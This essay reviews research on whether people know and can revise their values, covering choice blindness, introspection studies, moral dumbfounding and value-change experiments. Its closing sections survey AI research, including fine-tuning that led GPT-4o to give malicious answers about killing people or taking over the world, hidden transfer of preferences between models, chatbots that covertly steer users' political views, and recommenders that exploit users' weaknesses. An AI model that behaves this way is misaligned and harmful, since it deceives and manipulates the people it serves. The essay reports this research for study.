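*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the Swedish voting study in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. Magicians altered the answers of 56 people in the street. The participants missed most of the alterations they discussed, but none changed their voting intention. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. More than 3,000 people completed an online version, in which 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

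*Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) also suggests that people can defend altered answers without changing their broader judgements. Before the 2016 presidential election, the researchers altered New Yorkers' ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to make the ratings look more moderate. People corrected only 12 per cent of the alterations they discussed, and nearly all of them justified their apparently open-minded scores. But they then rated the candidates' competence as far apart as a comparison group did.

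Deep commitments don't always protect people, though. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Many participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Their religious attitudes, measured later, had moved towards the false answers by more than one standard deviation. People may come to believe an answer they think they gave, much as they come to like an appliance they chose. Religious participants noticed the alterations about as often as atheists did.

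The online study in Argentina suggests that people who accept an altered answer retain some trace of the original. On average, they rated their confidence in the altered answers they accepted at 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers that expressed a similar level of agreement. Rieznik and his colleagues conclude that people had detected the change unconsciously. Some may also have consciously doubted the answer and not bothered to say so.

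Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice more than they report. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. They pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked at a sheet showing all 30 pairs and picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not guessing.

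The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened when the computer showed the wrong photograph, even if they said nothing about it. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 study. Participants later picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, but their pupils again widened at unreported swaps, even those they never identified. The first experiment had too few swaps that went unidentified to test this.

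Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap at the time, but nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

These results cast doubt on how often choice blindness occurs, but they do not explain it away. A wider pupil shows that a person was surprised, but she may not have known why. People may also react differently to a computer, which could malfunction, than to a sheet of paper bearing their own marks. In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which suggests that trust in the experimenter affects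 whether people report a swap. Someone who sees her own mark next to a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it a minute ago, so it may be reasonable for her to conclude that she did. It is more troubling that she can then argue for it so fluently.

### Comparing what people report with how they choose

Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice false information about their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how well people understand choices nobody has tampered with. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

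The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually counted. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, and the value of a home is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights:

value = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her, while one that scores 0.3 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.425, so she should choose the first. A single choice is compatible with many weights, but 100 choices rule out most of them. The researchers improved on earlier studies by also allowing for simpler methods, such as going by one attribute or counting every relevant attribute equally. Only about 40 per cent of participants used the full calculation, which earlier studies had assumed everyone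 used.

For each participant, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. They also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that participant's weights.

| Choices | Average correlation for the people who chose | Average correlation for observers |
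|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

These figures are high. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. The correlations were high partly because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those people excluded, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at identifying the method they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with the roughly 17 per cent who would have done so by guessing.

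The observers matter because accurate reports alone would not refute Nisbett and Wilson. A woman might infer that size is important to her because she remembers repeatedly choosing the larger home, or just assume it is because most people care about size. An observer could do the same. If the woman still knows better than the observer how much weight she gives to size, she must have some further information. Nisbett and Wilson had used a similar comparison and found that outsiders' guesses matched readers' reports. Morris and his colleagues found that the people who made the choices were clearly more accurate than the observers, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy.

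The further information may come from introspection or from memory. Someone who once lived in a tiny flat may know that she hates small homes without noticing herself weighing size during the experiment. Morris and his colleagues think memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging. The researchers accept that neither finding rules out memory or other background knowledge.

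Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How introspective people rated themselves on questionnaires did not predict their accuracy. A person's sense that she understands her own choices is therefore poor evidence that she does.

### From weights to values

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the researchers asked people to report different things. In the home studies, the researchers gave participants a table of every relevant attribute and told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers were influenced by something they would never have considered a reason. People may therefore be good at judging how much weight they gave to the considerations they had in mind, but bad at noticing other influences. This fits most of the results, though Nisbett and Wilson's students also misjudged the effect of a passage they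 had just read.

Even someone who knows her weights may not know why she has them. A man may correctly report that he cared most about traffic noise when choosing a flat, and add that this is because he grew up beside a motorway. He can't tell from his memory of choosing the flat whether he is right about the cause. Morris and his colleagues did not ask people to explain their weights, and Nisbett and Wilson's argument is more plausible about such explanations than about the weights themselves.

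Knowing how one weighs attributes in a choice is also far from knowing what one values. The weights came from one set of choices, mostly about hypothetical homes, and the researchers warn that people might weigh the same attributes differently in real life. Someone might know exactly how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing whether she wanted to cook for her friends or to impress them. None of these experiments tested whether people can identify what they value most for its own sake.

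Rand's claim that the conscious mind can always find the premise behind a value is harder to defend if people can give fluent reasons even for an answer they never gave. Nietzsche was right that people sometimes find their reasons after they choose, but the home studies suggest that this isn't true of all choices. Most participants could say what had mattered to them, and they knew it better than someone who had watched them choose.

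Anna could try a rough version of the home study on herself. She could write down how much she thinks her decisions about her last 30 invitations depended on the client's importance, whether the senior partner was going, and how long it had been since she saw her friends. She could then check which invitations she accepted. If she went whenever the senior partner was going, and skipped dinners with more important clients when he wasn't, she probably cares more about impressing him than she thought.

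She could also ask a friend to guess. The people choosing homes had little reason to hide anything from themselves, but Morris and his colleagues point out that people may want to stay ignorant of what influences their social choices. A friend she has cancelled on six times at short notice may have noticed who else was coming to dinner.

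## Evidence on whether reasoning changes values

Suppose Anna's record of invitations confirms her friend's guess that she goes to client dinners mainly to impress the senior partner. Anna thinks this is a poor reason to miss a birthday. She may now care less about impressing him, or she may care as much as before and feel foolish about it.

Psychologists have changed people's values in many experiments, but a value can change without the person correcting a mistake. A student might rate equality lower just because a lazy flatmate annoyed him that day. To show that people are correcting their values, an experimenter needs evidence that they respond to the reasons they are given, for instance that good reasons change their values more than bad ones. Few experiments have tested this.

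### Judging first and looking for reasons afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement it seems to support. People feel at once that an act is wrong and then look for reasons. Haidt accepts that people change their moral views, but thinks they seldom do so by reflecting alone. More often, someone else says something that gives them a new intuition.

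Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with students in 2000. They told the students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, tell no one and feel closer afterwards. If a student objected that the siblings might have a disabled child, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Some students ran out of objections, admitted that they could not explain their view, and still said the act was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. According to Stanley and colleagues (2019), 80 per cent of the students condemned the act at first, and 68 per cent still did after failing to justify their judgement.

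In later work, Haidt and Björklund gave people something else to keep in mind during the interview. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes their finding that this left people dumbfounded more often, but did not change their judgements or make them easier or harder to persuade. If people had reached their judgements by reasoning, one would expect a distraction to affect the judgements too.

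Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students had reasons that the interviewers refused to count. A student need not believe a story just because the interviewer insists on it, and many people doubt that siblings could have sex without harming their relationship. Others think incest is wrong whatever its effects. When Royzman and his colleagues asked about both reasons, only 14 participants accepted neither. Three of them disapproved of the act, and only one of the three kept disapproving in the stubborn, puzzled way that Haidt describes. Stanley and his colleagues add that people may condemn the siblings for the harm they risked, much as we blame a drunk driver who gets home safely.

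Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people who accept a reason suggested by a researcher may not have based their judgment on it. They counted a reason only if people also mentioned it unprompted, and in two of their studies people also had to apply it consistently to other cases. By this standard, dumbfounding reappeared. The objection is fair, since people can sincerely defend even answers they never gave. But people who cannot state a reason on demand may still have one, and it can be sensible to keep a view after losing an argument about it. For example, most people who cannot refute Zeno's proof that a runner never finishes a race still believe that runners finish races.

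The interviews suggest that people often hold moral judgements more firmly than they can defend them, but they do not show that reasons have no effect on those judgements. People also change their moral judgements when nobody has offered them a reason. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked people three times, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in various emergencies. If people had changed their answers for reasons, the new answers should have lasted, and open-minded people should have changed theirs more often. Rehren concludes that reasons cannot easily explain the changes.

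### Values without supporting reasons

Most people never have to judge a case like Julie and Mark's, but they rely on values such as helpfulness every day. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested their suspicion that people cannot defend many of these values either, because everyone they know shares them and nobody attacks them.

Students rated how important certain values were to them, listed reasons why these values were or weren't important, and then rated them again. Other students listed their reasons for liking or disliking various drinks instead. Listing reasons for or against a value changed how students rated it. In a second experiment, this happened only when the researchers had not given the students reasons supporting the values.

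Maio and Olson infer that the students had few reasons of their own. Someone who already knows why she values equality learns nothing by writing her reasons down, so her rating should stay the same, but someone who has never thought about it has to use whatever comes to mind and may adjust her rating to match. This inference works whether or not the ratings rose. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) say in their review, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, that they did, while Maio and Olson say in their own summary only that the ratings changed.

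These changes were probably not corrections. In Maio and Olson's third experiment, some students were "high self-monitors", who readily adapt to what a situation seems to require. The ratings they gave after listing reasons predicted their related attitudes less well than their earlier ratings had. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found something similar in 1993, when they let students choose a poster to take home. A few weeks later, students who had first analysed why they liked or disliked the posters were less satisfied with their choice than students who had not, perhaps because they had chosen the poster that was easiest to praise.

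The experiments also don't show that anything is wrong with a value that lacks supporting reasons. A father may be unable to say why his son's happiness matters to him, and Frankfurt would say that he doesn't need to. But such a value may be easier to attack. Russo and her colleagues describe an experiment by Mark Bernard, Maio and Olson in which students worked through reasons for or against equality, read an essay attacking it and wrote a reply. These students then rated equality 0.57 standard deviations higher than a comparison group did. Even students who had begun with reasons against equality rated it higher, perhaps because they had practised answering those reasons.

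### Showing people a conflict in their values

Milton Rokeach tried to change values more directly, by making people aware of inconsistencies in their values and attitudes. He called this method self-confrontation. In his best-known experiment, students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values. Rokeach then told them that students there ranked freedom first on average and equality eleventh, and suggested that these students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He added that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher. The students compared these findings with their own rankings. Rokeach expected those who found a conflict to feel dissatisfied with themselves and to change their values to relieve that feeling.

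When Rokeach tested students 15 to 17 months after this procedure, they still ranked equality higher than they had before it. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, also wrote inviting them to join, and more than twice as many of them responded as students in a comparison group.

Self-confrontation has also helped people lose weight. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) first found that successful dieters valued wisdom above happiness more than unsuccessful dieters did. They then had 87 overweight adults rank their own values, and told some of them about this difference. Over two months, those who were told lost more weight than those who joined a discussion group or received no treatment, and they kept it off for another year. They also came to value wisdom more relative to happiness,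 which seemed to explain the weight loss. Lasting weight loss is much less likely than a questionnaire answer to reflect a wish to please the researchers.

It is less clear that people were resolving a conflict. Both procedures also told people what an admirable group valued, so a dieter might have copied the successful dieters without noticing an inconsistency in her own ranking.

A later experiment strengthens this worry. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) showed students a made-up ranking of values and told them it was the average ranking of their peers. Different groups saw different values at the top. The students read a short essay praising those values and wrote down why their peers might hold them. The values the researchers had picked became more important to the students, as did similar values that nobody had mentioned, and opposing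 values became less important.

If the same procedure can make one student care more about wealth and another more about equality, it does not detect which of their values were mistaken. The result also shows that a value can weaken without anyone arguing against it. If Anna came to care more about her friends, she might care less about her standing simply because the two values conflict.

### Reminders, feelings and arguments

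Russo and her colleagues found 25 experiments that had tried to change values in Schwartz's model. Most succeeded, with small to medium effects. Some relied on priming, in which a cue such as a picture brings a value to mind without any argument for it, while others asked people to think. The table shows how much the methods varied.

| What participants did | What changed | Did this give them a reason? |
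|---|---|---|
| Chinese students familiar with both cultures looked at ten pictures of Western or Chinese culture | Western pictures raised self-enhancement and openness to change; Chinese pictures raised self-transcendence and conservation | No |
| Students remembered someone comforting them when they were upset | Benevolence and universalism rose | No |
| Students imagined their own death | Benevolence rose | Perhaps, if they had forgotten that time is short |
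| Teenagers watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions | Universalism rose and conservation fell | Not an explicit one |
| Students imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values | Ratings rose, but after three months only three values were still higher | Perhaps, if they learned what achieving it would be like |
| Students read a message attacking equality | They thought less well of equality and were less sure of their opinion | Yes, though it may have been a bad one |

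The pictures cannot have corrected anyone's values, since a photograph of a temple is no evidence that tradition deserves more weight. They may only have made some values come to mind more easily when the students filled in the questionnaire. Priming results also call for caution because other researchers have failed to replicate several famous ones. The exercise in imagining achievement is the closest to Brandt's procedure, and most of its effects wore off. But the students did it only once, and Brandt wanted people to repeat their reflections many times.

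In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping people, recalling a time when they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade others that helping matters. They came to value benevolence more than did students who completed similar exercises about personality. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the change in values lasted at least four weeks. Since the students produced some of the arguments themselves, this looks more like reasoning than the pictures do. But they argued for only one side, and if half an hour of praising ambition would have moved them just as far the other way, the quality of their reasons mattered little.

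Most of these studies measured values again on the same day as the intervention, and almost all the participants were students. Researchers may also have left failed attempts unpublished. The medium effects that Pop and David report for interventions are therefore better evidence that psychologists can change people's values than that the changes last.

### Choices that break a person's own rule

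In a fairer test of reasoning, people would discover a real conflict and decide for themselves which side to give up. The statistician Leonard Savage had this experience in the 1950s, after the French economist Maurice Allais challenged him to choose between gambles. Savage thought about them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
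| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred A, which guarantees half a million dollars, to B. He also preferred D, which offers a much bigger prize than C at nearly the same odds. Then he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

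Savage was defending his own theory, so he had a motive to give in. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to choose between gambles for them. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. About 85 per cent accepted each of six standard rules. About 10 per cent accepted the opposite rules, for instance that someone with those preferences should get C rather than A.

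The participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them. Whenever someone broke a rule she had accepted, the researchers showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. The researchers paid people according to decisions picked at random from the experiment, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully. The table shows how often people gave each response, as a percentage of violations.

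| Rule they had broken | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| The rule against circular preferences | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| All six opposite rules | 20 | 35 | 33 |

In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices without removing the conflict. The comparison with the opposite rules makes the experiment valuable because it shows that people were not just obeying any rule they were shown. The researchers described both kinds of conflict in the same words, but people usually kept a sensible rule and changed their choices, whereas they dropped a perverse rule more often than they obeyed it. Most people whose preferences ran in a circle, the fault that a money pump exploits, changed them to remove the circle.

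Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found that this was clearly true of only two of the six rules, the rule against circular preferences and the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose should not change their choice. For example, someone who orders soup when the menu has soup, salad and pie should still order soup when the pie runs out. In a new online experiment with 451 people, those who had broken this second rule corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is real but smaller than in the original study, and 51 per cent of these participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have been thinking hard.

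Most people don't seem to correct themselves as Savage did. Bayle and his colleagues found no good evidence that people who broke Savage's rule were more inclined to obey it than its opposite. They also cite experiments in which people kept breaking the rule after reading arguments for it. Perhaps the rule is hard to apply, or perhaps people think, as Allais did, that certainty is worth giving something up for.

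People also became more consistent when they reconsidered choices about retirement investments. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices, then showed them where their answers conflicted. The students' new answers followed almost all the standard rules of rational choice more closely.

These experiments provide the clearest evidence of people correcting their preferences because of a reason, but the fault people corrected was structural irrationality, so someone who consistently preferred the larger of two pains would have had nothing to revise. The stakes were also small or imaginary, and people change their minds more easily about a $10 gamble than about a career.

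### An argument about meat

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether an ordinary ethics class affects what students do. In a study published in 2020, they assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

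The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for the others. Because these figures come from purchases rather than a questionnaire, the drop is less likely to be explained by a wish to please their teachers.

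The video in the first study might have put students off meat without giving them any new reason. In a second study, every student read James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, but only half watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. The argument or the discussion was probably enough to change some opinions. But the researchers did not give anyone a bad argument for comparison, and a student might have chosen a vegetarian meal because the most confident person in the discussion was a vegetarian.

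Even if Rachels's argument persuaded the students, it may not have changed any of their final values. Rachels begins from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most students probably accepted before they enrolled. He then argues that factory farms cause terrible pain and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to support them. A student could be convinced by this and care no more about suffering than before. Hume would say that she had learned what her existing concern for animals required. If so, reasoning can greatly change how people live without changing what they care about most.

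### Open and hidden persuasion

People are also more easily persuaded by open arguments than by hidden ones. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

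Some of the larger effect would probably have faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment on British political issues in which 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. If the same were true here, the open conversation would still have moved opinions by about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, roughly four times as much as the hidden persuasion.

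This counts against the idea that people mostly absorb their opinions from what they hear often, though the policy may seldom have come up in eight weeks of ordinary chat. Open persuasion seems to work partly because it offers evidence. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. But some of the chatbots' "facts" were false, so people who respond to evidence may still end up further from the truth.

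An opinion about a policy is not a value either. A man who learns that a tax on imports would raise the price of his neighbours' food may turn against the tax because he cares about his neighbours. He still cares about them and has only changed his mind about how to help them.

Anna could borrow an idea from these experiments. Suppose she spends half an hour writing about why her friends matter more than the senior partner's approval, and convinces herself. A week later, she could spend half an hour arguing as well as she can for her ambition. If she changes her mind, she has mostly learned that her own essays persuade her easily. If the second essay doesn't convince her because she keeps noticing that the partner has never remembered who came to dinner, she has found a reason that doesn't depend on which side she is arguing.

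## Telling human values from human errors, and how language models acquire values

Anna's friend guessed from her behaviour that she was trying to impress the senior partner. Some researchers in artificial intelligence want machines to make inferences like this, so that they can help people get what they value without anyone having to list it all. The best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain a person's choices. It usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and a machine that treated those mistakes as values would help people keep making them.

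### Many explanations of one smoker

Suppose a machine watches Joe, who smokes a cigarette every day after lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone like Joe values. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action by how much he values it, and a planner, which turns the scores into actions and includes all his biases. The machine sees only the actions, and many combinations would produce them:

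| What Joe values | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Smoking after lunch | He always does what he values most |
| Not smoking after lunch | He always does what he values least |
| Nothing | He smokes after lunch whatever he values |
| His health, more than the pleasure of smoking | He gives too much weight to whatever comes soonest |

In the first row, Joe wants to smoke and always acts to achieve that goal. In the second, he wants not to smoke and always acts against that goal. A machine would buy him cigarettes if it acted on the first description and hide them if it acted on the second.

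Watching Joe for longer does not help, because every explanation of his behaviour has a mirror image in which he values the opposite, and both predict the same behaviour in every situation. If his scores are *R* and his planner is *p*, his behaviour is *p*(*R*). Let –*R* be the same scores reversed, and let –*p* be the planner that does with any scores what *p* would do with their reverse. Then (–*p*)(–*R*) = *p*(*R*). If Joe says that he wishes he could quit, both explanations predict that too, because saying it is also behaviour.

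*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour does not fully determine the scores, even for someone who always chooses well. But a machine that knew he chose well could at least rely on his choices.

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The first three rows of the table are also short to write once the machine has a description of what Joe does. The last row, which most people would find more sensible, must also specify how strong his bias is in each situation, and his behaviour does not settle that. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last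 step as a conjecture, supported by examples such as people in different cultures explaining the same behaviour differently.

They compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly right, because whether Joe wants to quit is a fact about him, even if his behaviour does not reveal it. But calling his smoking an *error* also requires a standard for choosing well, which the machine cannot get from watching him.

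### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge all the time what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what human beings are likely to value and what counts as a fairly sensible choice. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine would also need some to make such judgments.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model in which people may have false beliefs and may care too little about anything delayed. In a simple version of its formula, something *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose a cigarette gives Joe pleasure worth 5 and a cough the next day with a badness of 8. After lunch, the pleasure counts for 5 and the cough for 8/2 = 4, so he smokes. A week earlier, the pleasure would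 have counted for 5/8, or about 0.63, and the cough for 8/9, or about 0.89, so he would have resolved not to smoke. Joe might throw away his cigarettes on Sunday and buy more on Monday. If he expected to give in, he might take a longer route back to the office to avoid the tobacconist.

From behaviour like this, the model can infer that someone values something they rarely choose. In one simulation, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that left out the bias inferred that he preferred doughnuts, but the new model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. People shown similar episodes also tended to explain them by temptation.

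The model's designers also assumed that Joe's real values are the undiscounted 5 and 8. Someone else could say that after lunch Joe really cares less about tomorrow, an attitude Parfit might call irrational. Joe's behaviour does not show which description is right.

A machine could also use what it already knows about a person's beliefs and other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. If the machine knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably meant to buy tuna. Similarly, if Joe values his health and thinks smoking barely affects it, he probably smokes because of that false belief. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help Joe smoke, as he wants, or go by what he would want if he knew the truth. Full-information accounts favour the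 second option.

It might also help to examine a person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice deciding whether to call Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. She wants the money if she calls because her cards are strong, and wants to flatter Bob if she calls because his confident manner suggests that he will win. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which she wants, but they would first have to know which events in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

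### Learning people's weaknesses

A machine that learned to separate people's values from their errors would also learn their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video appealed to the user's preferences, and another five, such as cliff-hangers, exploited the user's irrationality. A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, while a system that always chose the video they would most prefer managed about 46 per cent. But compared with doing something else, each recommendation from the second system left users about 3 points better off on average, while each one from the fully informed system left them about 2.4 points worse off.

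Of the systems designed to keep people watching, the one that started with information about only their preferences did the least harm. The one that started with information about only their weaknesses exploited those weaknesses immediately, but did less harm as it learned their preferences.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values. Their simulation illustrates this but is not independent evidence for it, because they assumed that users benefit only when their preferences are satisfied. The all-knowing system did harm because its goal was to keep people watching. With the same knowledge and a better goal, it could have recommended the videos they preferred.

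### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models such as ChatGPT first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they absorb human values this way. By values he means systematic preferences for some options over others. He thinks the models have no goals of their own, because goals belong to living things that must keep themselves alive. Experimenters can study what changes a model's answers without deciding whether he is right.

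After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that had security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about killing people or taking over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the team had selected for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

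These studies measure how often a grader, usually another model, judges a model's answers harmful or malicious, rather than measuring the model's values in the sense of lasting priorities.

The flawed code alone does not explain the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and his colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The intentions implied by the examples seem to have mattered more than the code itself. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, but he probably would not have expected careless work in a craft to corrupt a person's wider moral views.

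Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, included robbing a bank among its suggestions when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. Training on just 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by the flawed code.

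These results suggest that fine-tuning brought out a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate, which would explain why narrow training had such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation. It reports that blocking similar patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and looks for the cause in how the training examples relate to what the model has already learned.

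When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 other models on flawed code, only two, both very large, showed the effect consistently. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, they could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rates also shift substantially when different judges score the same answers.

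### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model acquires a preference from another through data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only replies made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. They then asked the student about its favourite animal. When the model's standard opening instruction was used in both training and testing, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. With an instruction that called the model ChatGPT instead, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

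When Nief and his colleagues trained the student with the standard instruction but omitted that instruction from the test, the figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all the model's internal settings during training instead of training a small add-on. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a preference can also pass to a student from a judge model that writes nothing the student sees and only scores the student's own answers.

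The student may also end up with a different preference from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested favourite colours, animals and cities in five models. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

A "preference" in these experiments is only a higher probability of giving a certain answer, which is much less than a value that guides choices. Still, a reader would find no reference to wolves in the lists of numbers, so the result contrasts with the research on people, which offers little good evidence that they come to like things through pairings they never notice.

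### Training a model to express a value

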